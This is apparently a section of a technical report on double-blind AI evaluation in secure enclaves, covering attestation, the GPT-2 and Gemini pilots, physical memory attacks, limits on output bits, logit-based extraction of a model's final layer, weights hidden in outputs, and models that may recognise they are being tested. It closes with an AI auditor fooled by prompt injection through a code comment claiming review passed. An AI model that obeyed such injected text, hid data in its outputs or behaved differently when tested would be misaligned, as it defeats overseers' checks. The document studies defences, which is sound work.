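An enclave avoids most of this overhead because it runs the model normally. Software inside the enclave decrypts the data and works on it in plaintext, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains. The model uses its actual weights and doesn't need an approximation of softmax.

Running the test inside attested hardware makes secrecy depend on the hardware and its maker as well as on a mathematical assumption. Unlike in a joint computation, the weights and the questions are held together in readable form, and only the chip's design prevents people from reading them. If the chip has a flaw, or its maker loses control of a signing key, both can leak without anyone breaking a cipher.

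### From agreed code to an erased machine

The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model and the evaluator with 1,000 questions could run their test in seven steps. The steps largely follow the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe for PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

1. The parties agree on the code that will load the weights, ask the questions, mark the answers and report the score. Each party reads the code and approves it, so at this stage they rely on their own judgement and on each other's approval.
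2. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new memory-encryption key, and the machine records a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. The party that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege.
3. Each party asks for an attestation report and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. The report carries the chip's signature, and a certificate from the chip's maker vouches for the chip. If the graphics processor (GPU) has its own enclave, the parties check that too, relying on the GPU maker's signature.
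4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The key for these connections comes from the attestation report, so both parties still rely on the chip maker's signature. At 24 gigabits per second, the speed of the link in the TRUCE tests, the 16 gigabytes of weights arrive in just over five seconds.
5. The software in the enclave checks that both parties have approved the code, and then runs it.
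6. The enclave releases the agreed output, here the score of 712, to whichever party the agreement names. It can sign the output as well. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed and timestamped record that links the result to fingerprints of the input, the model and the marking rules, so an auditor can later check which versions produced it.
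7. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable. The parties get no separate proof of this. They rely on the code they approved and on the chip maker's design.

In the 2026 PySyft procedure, the parties upload their secrets before giving final approval, and the software holds the data until both approve. A 2024 version transferred the secrets only after approval, which is less risky if either side backs out.

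### What the chip signs

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The signature has to cover more than the evaluation program, because a dishonest operating system could copy the questions before the program ever saw them. Each layer of software therefore computes a hash (the fingerprint) of the next layer before handing over control. Let L_1, …, L_n be the layers, from the firmware up to the evaluation program, and H the hash function. In simplified form, the chain is

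m_1 = H(L_1), m_2 = H(m_1, L_2), …, m_n = H(m_(n−1), L_n).

A change to any layer changes m_n, which is called the measurement. The chip signs m_n together with a public key that the enclave has just generated and a random number r chosen by the party requesting the report.

Bicakci lists three checks on such a report. The signature must be valid under the maker's certificates, which rules out a fake chip. The measurement must match the expected value, which rules out different software. The random number must be the one just sent, which rules out a replayed report. The report also contains the enclave's public key, and the evaluator encrypts the questions with it so that only the enclave the report describes can read them. Without this key, a dishonest host could pass on a genuine report from one enclave while collecting the questions on an unprotected machine.

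The evaluator also needs to know which value of m_n to expect. The number alone shows that the software is fixed, but not what it does. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program and hence the same measurement. The evaluator can compile the code itself or ask an auditor to do so. If the software has been substituted, one honest person can expose this by publishing the mismatch.

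Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal microcode, because their source code is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable, since the evaluator has to trust the chip maker's signature anyway. These layers are also identical for all customers, so a host cannot use them to target one evaluator.

An attestation report describes the software as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that permits remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the parties have received the signed hash. The operating system inside the enclave therefore must not support remote login, a keyboard or a screen. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes private chat with a language model in an enclave, similarly promises confidentiality only if the user runs or inspects the virtualisation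 code. Bicakci adds that attestation certifies which model and rules processed an input, but not that the resulting judgement was good. A marking program with a bug could produce a wrong score even when its attestation report is valid.

### Code that a party wants to hide

The developer and the evaluator can also give away secrets by letting each other read their code. The developer's program for running the model reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's marking program reveals the evaluator's method.

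Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small pieces. Even a secret neural network is built from elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are available in public libraries like PyTorch. The developer can hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks this, and the enclave attests the result. The evaluator can hide its marking method in the same way.

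The list controls where data can go better than it controls what the permitted output contains. Copying a number is an elementary operation, so a blacked-out marking program might copy some weights into its "score". Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude operations that leak the developer's property, but operations that are harmless on their own can also leak it in combination. The developer would therefore also want to limit the size of the output. With a whole-number score between 0 and 1,000, the program could leak only about ten bits per run.

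### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined tried the approach in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that they believe this was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclave for AI evaluation across two organisations. The H100 was the first GPU with an enclave.

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, in place of its own models, and AISI hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine that combined the H100 with an AMD processor. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation reports. Other organisations could have run them, but the parties would have had to trust whoever did.

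Each organisation also published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code, and the researcher received the results.

Creating, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. About 4% of that time, 1 minute and 11 seconds, was spent moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the results. Before the call, each organisation had set up its own cluster of servers and changed its firewall rules. The pilot used a small model and five rows of data, so its running time is a poor guide to how long a serious test would take, and a review of real secrets would probably take longer than half an hour. The pilot still showed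 that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out.

The researcher could see the full architecture of GPT-2, which did no harm because the model is public, but a developer with a secret architecture would have needed further protection. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow, and some asked for something like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

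### Gemini and the unused prompts

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had put one of its own commercial models, the light, low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, through such a test. Two outside organisations tested it, first the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and then the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

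AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a test of how models respond to hazardous requests, maintained by the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who supplied them had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and even the working groups behind the benchmark had mostly not seen them. If AVERI had sent the prompts through an ordinary API, they would no longer have been unseen. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

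The tests ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud environment for customers who want to work together on private data. The machine had an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's outputs, which its staff then graded.

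AVERI therefore received the model's replies, not just a score. In the diagram of the framework by Trask and colleagues, however, only aggregate results leave the enclave, as in the locked room. In the test, AVERI learned about as much from each prompt as it would have through an API. The advantage over an API was that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies, according to OpenMined.

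Neither the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined nor the joint technical report gives the number of prompts, the model's results or a measured running time. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's blog. All 30 of the report's authors belong to organisations that took part, half of them to Google. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and engineers will agree to such a test, but it provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is and little about how much time and computing the test required.

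The claim to be first also needs its qualifiers. Microsoft's trial with the lung X-ray model had already used joint computation to keep a model and a test secret from each other's owners. MLCommons had also evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside Confidential Space. The 2026 evaluation was new because it ran a leading developer's commercial language model on another organisation's closed test in an enclave.

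### When the developer also runs the cloud

An enclave normally splits trust between the cloud provider and the chip maker. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and it also supplied much of the software. The table lists the main parts of the system and the basis AVERI had for trusting each, according to Trask and colleagues.

| Part of the system | Supplier | Grounds for trusting it |
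|---|---|---|
| Processor with TDX | Intel | Intel's certificate; the lowest layers are closed |
| H100 | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's attestation software |
| Operating system in Confidential Space | Google | Open source, published reference values and an externally validated build process, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds |
| Service that signs and verifies the attestation report | Google | Google's word |
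| PySyft | OpenMined | Open source |
| Software that runs Gemini | Google | Partly closed, so AVERI could not inspect all of it |

If TDX worked as designed, Google's administrators could not use their control of the host's software to read the enclave's memory. A contract or a promise not to keep logs cannot provide that protection.

Memory encryption doesn't protect data from code inside the enclave, however, and the closed Gemini software handled the prompts in plaintext. Trask and colleagues had hoped to run the model using only layers from open libraries, but judged the engineering too difficult for this project. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. This makes an accidental leak less likely but doesn't establish what the closed code could do.

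Google was also involved in verification. An evaluator who accepts the verdict of Google's service, instead of checking Intel's signature directly, has to trust Google as well as Intel. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and say they intend to revisit it.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." This is true only if the closed code worked as intended and the verification service was honest. The arrangement is a clear improvement on an API for the most common worry, that prompts drift into training data through ordinary logs. But for protection against deliberate cheating, AVERI depended more on Google's good faith than Trask and colleagues' phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and doing so would have meant deceiving several partners in a project it was publicising.

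A neutral host would restore the separation of roles, as Azure did in 2024, when Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator. But the weights would then be in another company's data center, and Trask and colleagues observe that model owners want to keep weights within their own infrastructure. Model owners would concede less by accepting an independent verification service or by opening more of the software. Google Cloud describes an open-source host stack that it engineered with Apple for Apple's Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders could verify the stack. Publishing the host software would still leave the software that runs the model closed.

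### Timing and traffic between GPUs

A computation can leak information through more than its output, for instance through how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Security researchers call these side channels. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention several past attacks on enclaves in ordinary processors, including some that read fragments of data inside the processor and others that deliberately caused faults. They argue that the discoveries made these enclaves more mature and increased public trust in them. When they wrote, GPU enclaves had a much shorter record and were still in public beta.

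The memory key doesn't prevent leaks through timing. If the host can see when each answer begins and ends, it can estimate the answer's length, even though every word stays encrypted. To hide the length, the enclave could pad its answers to a fixed length or release everything at the end, though either would take more time.

Large models add another source of leaks because they do not fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 2,000 gigabytes, so it would need 25 H100s of 80 gigabytes for the weights alone. The GPUs send each other intermediate results for every token. Encrypting this traffic hides its content but not the timing or size of the messages. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing could reveal proprietary information about the model. For example, a regular pattern might show how the developer divided the network among the GPUs.

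Whose secrets are at risk depends on who runs the machines. A developer that runs its own already knows its architecture, so it could learn from the traffic only about the evaluator's test, such as the length of each question. A neutral cloud provider could learn something about both the architecture and the test. Neither pilot used a cluster of GPUs, so neither tested this problem. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next milestone.

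Some AI chips don't have their own enclave. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic considers both native support in the AI chip and a bridge from an enclave in the main processor. With a bridge, the evaluator has another connection to check.

### Attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat enclaves by placing a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, SGX is Intel's older enclave technology, and SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines. The table draws on notices from Intel and reports by Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), The Hacker News (2025) and SecurityWeek.

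| Attack | Memory | Technology affected | Guarantee that failed | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Secrecy, including that of attestation keys | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity | $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's GPU enclaves | Secrecy, including that of attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

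Losing an attestation key does more damage than losing the contents of one machine's memory. In *TEE.fail*, the researchers obtained such keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Someone with a stolen key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The signature is valid, the measurement is correct and the random number is fresh, so an evaluator that makes all three of Bicakci's checks will send its questions to an unprotected computer. With the same keys, the researchers ran AI workloads that appeared to use NVIDIA's confidential mode but had no enclave protection, without breaking the GPU itself.

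All three attacks require physical access to the server, so an evaluator or hacker who connects over the internet cannot carry them out. The cloud provider's technicians and others with access to the machine room could, as could anyone able to tamper with the server before installation.

The chip makers did not dispute that the attacks work. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. It repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the TEE.fail attack extended the problem to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said that it planned no mitigations. A separate AMD notice, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, responds in the same way to a report from researchers at KU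 Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck.

Keysight confirms that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks, so the makers never promised to protect against them. The exclusion makes sense for a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers or a careless administrator. It suits a model evaluation less well, because the company that owns the building may have a reason to read the test.

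The Gemini pilot relied on TDX and an H100, and TEE.fail had shown ten months earlier how to bypass the protections of both. Yet Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory, and they do not discuss these attacks among the limits of their set-up. Their central assumption, that the cloud provider and the hardware maker would have to collude, is too optimistic, because a provider willing to tamper with its own servers might need no help from Intel.

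Where the enclave runs determines which secret this kind of attack can expose. If the developer hosts the test, only the questions are at risk, because the developer already has the weights. If the evaluator hosted it, a successful attack would give the evaluator a copy of the weights, which is a far greater loss. On a neutral cloud, the provider could obtain both. A developer therefore has good reason to insist on hosting the test, but an evaluator with especially dangerous questions has good reason to refuse that arrangement.

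### Time and trust compared with cryptography

For the example test, an enclave is far faster than the cryptographic methods. In Rajore and colleagues' unencrypted run, Llama2-7B took 53 seconds per 1,000 one-token answers. An enclave with 5% overhead would take about 56 seconds, compared with 3.4 hours for joint computation.

These running times are short, and Trask and colleagues conclude from both pilots that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind evaluation more than computing does. Joint computation also needs agreements and reviewed code, but users of attested hardware must examine an operating system, a GPU driver and a verification service too.

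In a joint computation, an evaluator who takes its own machine apart finds only masked or encrypted weights, whereas a single compromised enclave machine can expose everything. However, most of the fast joint protocols assume that every party follows the rules, while an attested enclave runs only the approved code even if one party tries to cheat.

Bicakci regards homomorphic encryption, joint computation and zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for large language models in the near term and builds his own system on enclaves. He suggests a hybrid in which an enclave runs the model and a cryptographic protocol adds up the scores. This hybrid could hide individual scores from the enclave's host, but a physical attack could still expose the weights and questions while the model is running.

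Another combination would place each party's half of a joint computation in its own enclave. The parties could then rent neighbouring machines from the same cloud company, which would have to break into both to combine the shares. The test would still take hours instead of a minute, so this makes sense only for a small model or a short test with unusually valuable secrets. Nobody has run a model far above 13 billion parameters with conventional cryptographic protection. For models that large, enclaves are the only one of these options close to practical, though neither pilot ran one across the many GPUs that the largest models need.

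## Choosing the function and limiting what its output gives away

Even a perfect enclave, joint computation or functional encryption scheme releases f(M). Every definition of secrecy allows this, even if f returns all 16 gigabytes of weights. Choosing f is therefore a security decision, which the developer has to make before any cryptography starts. Rich outputs carry an extra risk under indistinguishability-based security, which may then guarantee almost nothing.

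No developer would knowingly agree to a function that returns the model's weights, but a function that looks like an ordinary test can still return a great deal of information about the model. An evaluator who hides the function's code can also make it return something other than a test result.

### How many bits each output can carry

An output with N possible values can carry at most log2(N) bits of information about the model. The table extends the earlier counts for a total score and right-or-wrong marks to richer outputs from one run of the example test. It assumes 100-token answers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits. Logits are the raw numbers that a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. All the figures are upper bounds from simple arithmetic.

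| What f returns | Calculation | Most bits per run | Runs needed to carry 1.28×10^11 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from 0 to 1,000 | log2(1,001) | 10 | 12.8 billion |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 128 million |
| The text of every answer | 1,000 × 100 × 17 | 1.7 million | About 75,000 |
| All the logits, at 16 bits each | 1,000 × 100 × 128,000 × 16 | 2×10^11 | 1 |

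The output of an honest run carries much less information than the last row allows. In a model shaped like Llama-3-8B, the final layer calculates all 128,000 logits from a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. Anyone who knew the final layer and the hidden states could therefore work out every logit. At 16 bits per number, the layer takes 8.4×10^9 bits and the 100,000 hidden states take 6.6×10^9, so the logits carry at most 1.5×10^10 bits, about 12% of the size of the weights. This tighter limit applies only if the numbers in the output really are the model's logits, because a dishonest program could fill the same space with weights.

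### What a few bits can be worth

These counts limit how much of the weight file can leave the enclave, but they don't measure how valuable the information is. One bit can reveal to an evaluator whether a certain phrase switches off the model's safeguards. A developer would probably mind that more than losing 10,000 arbitrary bits of the weight file, which amount to 625 of the 8 billion weights.

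A test score can reveal a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, chosen so that a model can't reason its way to the answers. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so a model's accuracy indicates roughly how many it has. The researchers fitted this relationship on 93 models of known size from 19 vendors. When they left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of two.

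For the example model, a factor of 1.48 gives an estimate between 5.4 and 11.8 billion parameters. The number of correct answers out of 1,400 takes less than 11 bits. A developer that padded its encrypted weight file to hide the model's size could still reveal that size, at least roughly, by agreeing to this test.

Individual answers can reveal more. The same researchers compared models' wrong answers about rare facts and could use the overlap to distinguish models that share weights from models retrained independently. An evaluator could use such answers to find out whether a secret model was derived from a public one.

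### Recovering a layer from the logits

Logits can also reveal some of the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of commercial models through their ordinary APIs. Write W for the final layer, a table with l rows (one per token in the vocabulary) and h columns (one per number in the hidden state). The attack works as follows when the API returns full logits:

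1. The attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than h, and arranges the n lists of logits as the columns of a table Q.
2. Each list is W multiplied by a hidden state, so Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The columns of Q may have 128,000 entries each, but they vary in at most h independent directions.
3. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, shows how many independent directions there are. A sharp drop in the singular values separates real directions from rounding errors, and its position gives h.
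4. The same calculation produces W·G, where G is an unknown table of h by h numbers. This is the final layer up to a change of coordinates.

On Pythia-1.4B, a public model, slightly more than 2,048 lists of logits were enough to find the width of 2,048. The method also recovered the 8,192 width of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to within about two.

Commercial APIs returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but some let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. By varying the biases over many queries, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the logits for every token. They extracted the entire final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, which revealed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand.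 These prices apply to the APIs of early 2024, before OpenAI and Google changed them to make the attack harder.

An evaluation that returned full logits would again expose the model's final layer, and would make it easiest to extract. The example model has a width of 4,096, so 41 answers of 100 tokens, with one list of logits per token, would be enough. The final layer contains 128,000 × 4,096, or 524 million, weights, about 6.6% of the model. Carlini and colleagues did not recover any deeper layers. Earlier attacks had copied whole networks, but only much smaller and simpler ones. Carlini and colleagues say those methods fail on commercial language models for several reasons, including the models' size, their attention layers and the limited precision of their outputs.

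### Copying what the model can do

A competitor may not need a model's weights if it can collect the model's answers and train a substitute on them that behaves the same way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this functionality extraction, and treats the recovery of weights or architecture separately. *JudgeStealer* (2026) cites an earlier attack, Model Leeching, that used this method to transfer ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability at a particular task to a smaller model. Hurel and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to train its own models on the output of OpenAI's models.

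The example test produces 100,000 tokens of answers, about the length of a novel. That is probably too little to copy a general-purpose model, though it could help someone copy a narrow skill. An evaluator that marks answers with a secret model should also be careful about giving the developer individual marks, because these could help the developer copy that model's ability to judge answers. *JudgeStealer* is about this kind of copying.

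API providers can monitor their traffic for such copying. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query in an attack may look plausible, so the evidence has to come from many requests. In a double-blind evaluation the developer can't read the queries, so only the software inside the enclave could do this monitoring.

### A marking program that returns weights

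Instead of running a real test, the evaluator could submit a program that ignores the questions, reads a chosen weight from memory and returns it as the score. If the output must be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, extracting one 16-bit weight takes two runs. The program doesn't need to run the model, so each run could finish almost at once. The developer's protection therefore comes from limiting the number of runs.

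A cleverer program would do its work inside the enclave and return only the valuable part. For example, it could search for a phrase that switches off the model's safeguards. A ten-token phrase takes 170 bits, so the program could encode it in the 1,000 right-or-wrong marks of a single run. The marks would look like ordinary results to the developer.

A program that returns the score as a 64-bit number can reveal up to 64 bits instead of ten, and the extra digits may look like harmless rounding. The program could also send information by varying its running time, so the enclave should release every result at a fixed time.

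Hidden messages are harder to rule out when the output is text. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so a dishonest program could pick among plausible tokens to spell out a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this problem for a hacked server that hides weights in its replies to users. Its method calculates how likely each token was if the model had generated the text normally. Legitimate runs also differ slightly, so the check limits the hidden information but does not eliminate it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistical tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. An enclave could apply such a test to the model's answers before releasing them. The test would be less useful for a number that the evaluator's own secret program calculates,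 because there is no known normal process to compare it with.

### Reviewing the function without reading the test

The developer could catch a program that does something other than what the evaluator claims by reading it, but the program may contain the questions and marking method, which the evaluator wants to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that both sides could veto any computation in the 2024 trial with GPT-2. A veto protects the developer only if the developer can tell which computations are dangerous.

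For simple tests, the parties can separate the program from the data. They agree on a public template that asks the model each question, compares its answer with the reference answer, and returns the number of correct answers. The evaluator then supplies only the questions and reference answers, which the developer never sees. Because the output depends on the weights only through the model's answers, the evaluator can learn no more than it could from an API that ran the same questions and returned only the number correct.

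The evaluator can still choose questions that reveal something other than the model's ability. For example, it could ask about the developer's hidden instructions to the model and supply a guess as each reference answer. The evaluator could check 1,000 guesses in one run if f returned a mark for every question, but would learn at most ten bits if f returned only the total.

Templates are less suitable when the evaluator needs its own marking program. Mock assets, like those in the 2024 trial, let the evaluator write and debug that program without the real model. Trask and colleagues consider mocks optional, because a party whose model or test uses a standard interface can name that interface instead. The developer could also run the evaluator's program on a mock model and inspect the results, but a program designed to cheat could detect the mock and produce harmless results, much as Volkswagen's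 software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

PySyft's blacked-out code doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor can still use the hidden sections to misuse the permitted output. *Attestable Audits* (2025) considers a setting in which auditors share their code and data only with regulators. A regulator could then review the program on the developer's behalf, but one more organisation would see the test.

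The developer gets a firmer guarantee by restricting the output itself. A short public program can check the output of the evaluator's secret code and release it only if it is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. Both parties can read this program and check through attestation that it is running. Apart from side channels, the secret code can then reveal at most ten bits, whatever it does. But the public program can't distinguish a score from part of a weight or the model's width, so it works best alongside a review of the secret code.

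### Rounding, noise and shared budgets

The parties can often shorten the output without losing much. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample, a score of 712 has a standard error of about 14 questions. Rounding to the nearest ten adds little to that uncertainty and reduces the output from 10 bits to 6.7. A pass-or-fail result takes one bit. Rounding does more harm when an evaluator compares two versions of a model on the same questions, because smaller differences can then be meaningful.

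Random noise has a similar effect. If the enclave adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the score, the result can carry at most about 5.6 bits. But an evaluator that can repeat the test can average the noise away. To prevent this, the enclave could return the same noisy result each time it runs the same program, but a dishonest evaluator could get new noise by changing one irrelevant line. So the developer also has to limit the number of runs.

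Like the collusion bound q, that limit has to cover all evaluators together. If 20 evaluators each run 50 tests that return one score each, the developer releases at most 10,000 bits. If the same tests returned a mark for every question, the total would be a million bits, the size of 62,500 weights. Either total is a tiny part of the model, so the limit protects the weights well, but it does little to protect facts such as the model's size, which take only a few bits to state.

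How strict the budget needs to be depends on what the public can already get. If the developer sells access to the model through an API, an evaluator that receives the same kind of answers learns little that a paying customer couldn't. The budget matters more for unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and logits or other data that customers never see. A strict budget can hinder oversight, because evaluators who test early could use up the runs that others need later.

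### Access to the model's internals

Some evaluations need access to a model's internals as well as its answers. Trask and colleagues mention probing a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and steering, in which the evaluator changes those numbers and watches the effect. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need such access because models may recognise that they are being tested. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need this access to uncover hidden risks.

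*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. The lowest gives evaluators the model's answers and minimal information, while the highest adds its internals and comprehensive information. The highest level probably allows the most accurate risk assessments, and tools that protect the developer's secrets are among the conditions that might make it suitable. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels, with logits in the middle one and full access to activations in the highest.

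Outputting raw activations would reveal a great deal. A model shaped like Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each passing on 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is 2.1 million bits per token, or 2.1×10^11 bits for the 100,000 answer tokens of the example test. The raw count again exceeds the size of the weights. If the evaluator could see the inputs and outputs of a single table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, 4,096 independent examples would let it solve for all 16.8 million weights, apart from rounding errors.

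An evaluator rarely needs to take all of this out of the enclave. For instance, a probe is often a list of numbers v that the enclave multiplies by the activations a. The enclave can then compare the result, v·a, with a threshold to decide whether the model shows some pattern, such as one associated with lying. It can release one bit per answer, or only the number of answers above the threshold.

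*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a general system for this kind of access. The evaluator works through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which exposes analytical signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. Everything that leaves the enclave passes through a controlled exit, which is intended to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. The threat model centres on the developer's fear that the evaluator's access will leak trade secrets. The system has three deployment options that distribute trust differently, so that developers with different worries might agree to take part.

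The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, which seems optimistic after the physical attacks of 2025. It is more cautious about the interface, a concrete design that someone still has to build and test. The interface would determine how much an evaluator can extract, and there is no experimental evidence yet that its planned limits on leaks would hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that organisations have put in place.

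### Activation capture on a large model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of such a system. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the work and was written for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. The two sides distrust each other, and the auditor also wants to be sure that the agreed computation ran on the right weights. Pour Demain's design would let auditors capture activations, steer the model, study which of its specialised parts handle each token, and calculate input gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Access rules and exit controls restrict what the auditor can take away.

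Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and copied out its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave increased the running time by 33% to 38%. The table gives their breakdown, in which the times in seconds appear to come from a different model, since the percentages for GLM-5.1 are given separately.

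| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Shortcut off, no activation capture | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Shortcut off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The shortcut is a recording of the instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU for each token. The GPU normally replays this recording, but vllm-lens can't copy the activations during a replay. Without the recording, the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token, and the enclave slows each exchange by encrypting it. The capture tool itself adds little delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the shortcut only for the layers the auditor wants to study.

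The 33% to 38% increase is relative to a run that was already slow. A run with activation capture inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as a normal run without an enclave. That would still be practical for many evaluations.

The experiment is good evidence that activation capture works in an enclave on a very large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to steal weights through the permitted outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the exit controls would stop a dishonest auditor. A developer would want to limit input gradients more tightly than a probe's yes-or-no result. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that someone with access to gradients can copy a small two-layer network almost bit for bit, though nobody has shown this for a large language model.

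### An AI auditor inside the enclave

A language model could also act as the trusted reviewer. In one design, the two parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the steps and the permitted outputs. An openly available model then runs inside an enclave, reads private material from both sides and follows the plan. For the example test, the model could review f without showing the developer the test. It would check the evaluator's secret marking program against rules both parties have signed, and the developer would learn only whether the program is acceptable.

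The design assumes that each party may try to learn more than the plan allows, or to make the auditor deviate from it, but doesn't want to be caught. Both parties trust the enclave hardware and trust the model to classify ordinary material correctly. An ordinary program that controls the output can limit each run to releasing a single bit, even if someone fools the model.

The auditing model may not be difficult to fool. A dishonest evaluator could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction to the auditor in its code, such as a comment stating that the program has already passed review. Because the auditing model is public, the evaluator could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. Proposed defences include choosing at random among several auditing models, so that one trick has to work on all of them, and letting each party add its own secret filter. An honest evaluator whose program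 the auditor wrongly rejects could appeal by submitting further evidence inside the enclave.

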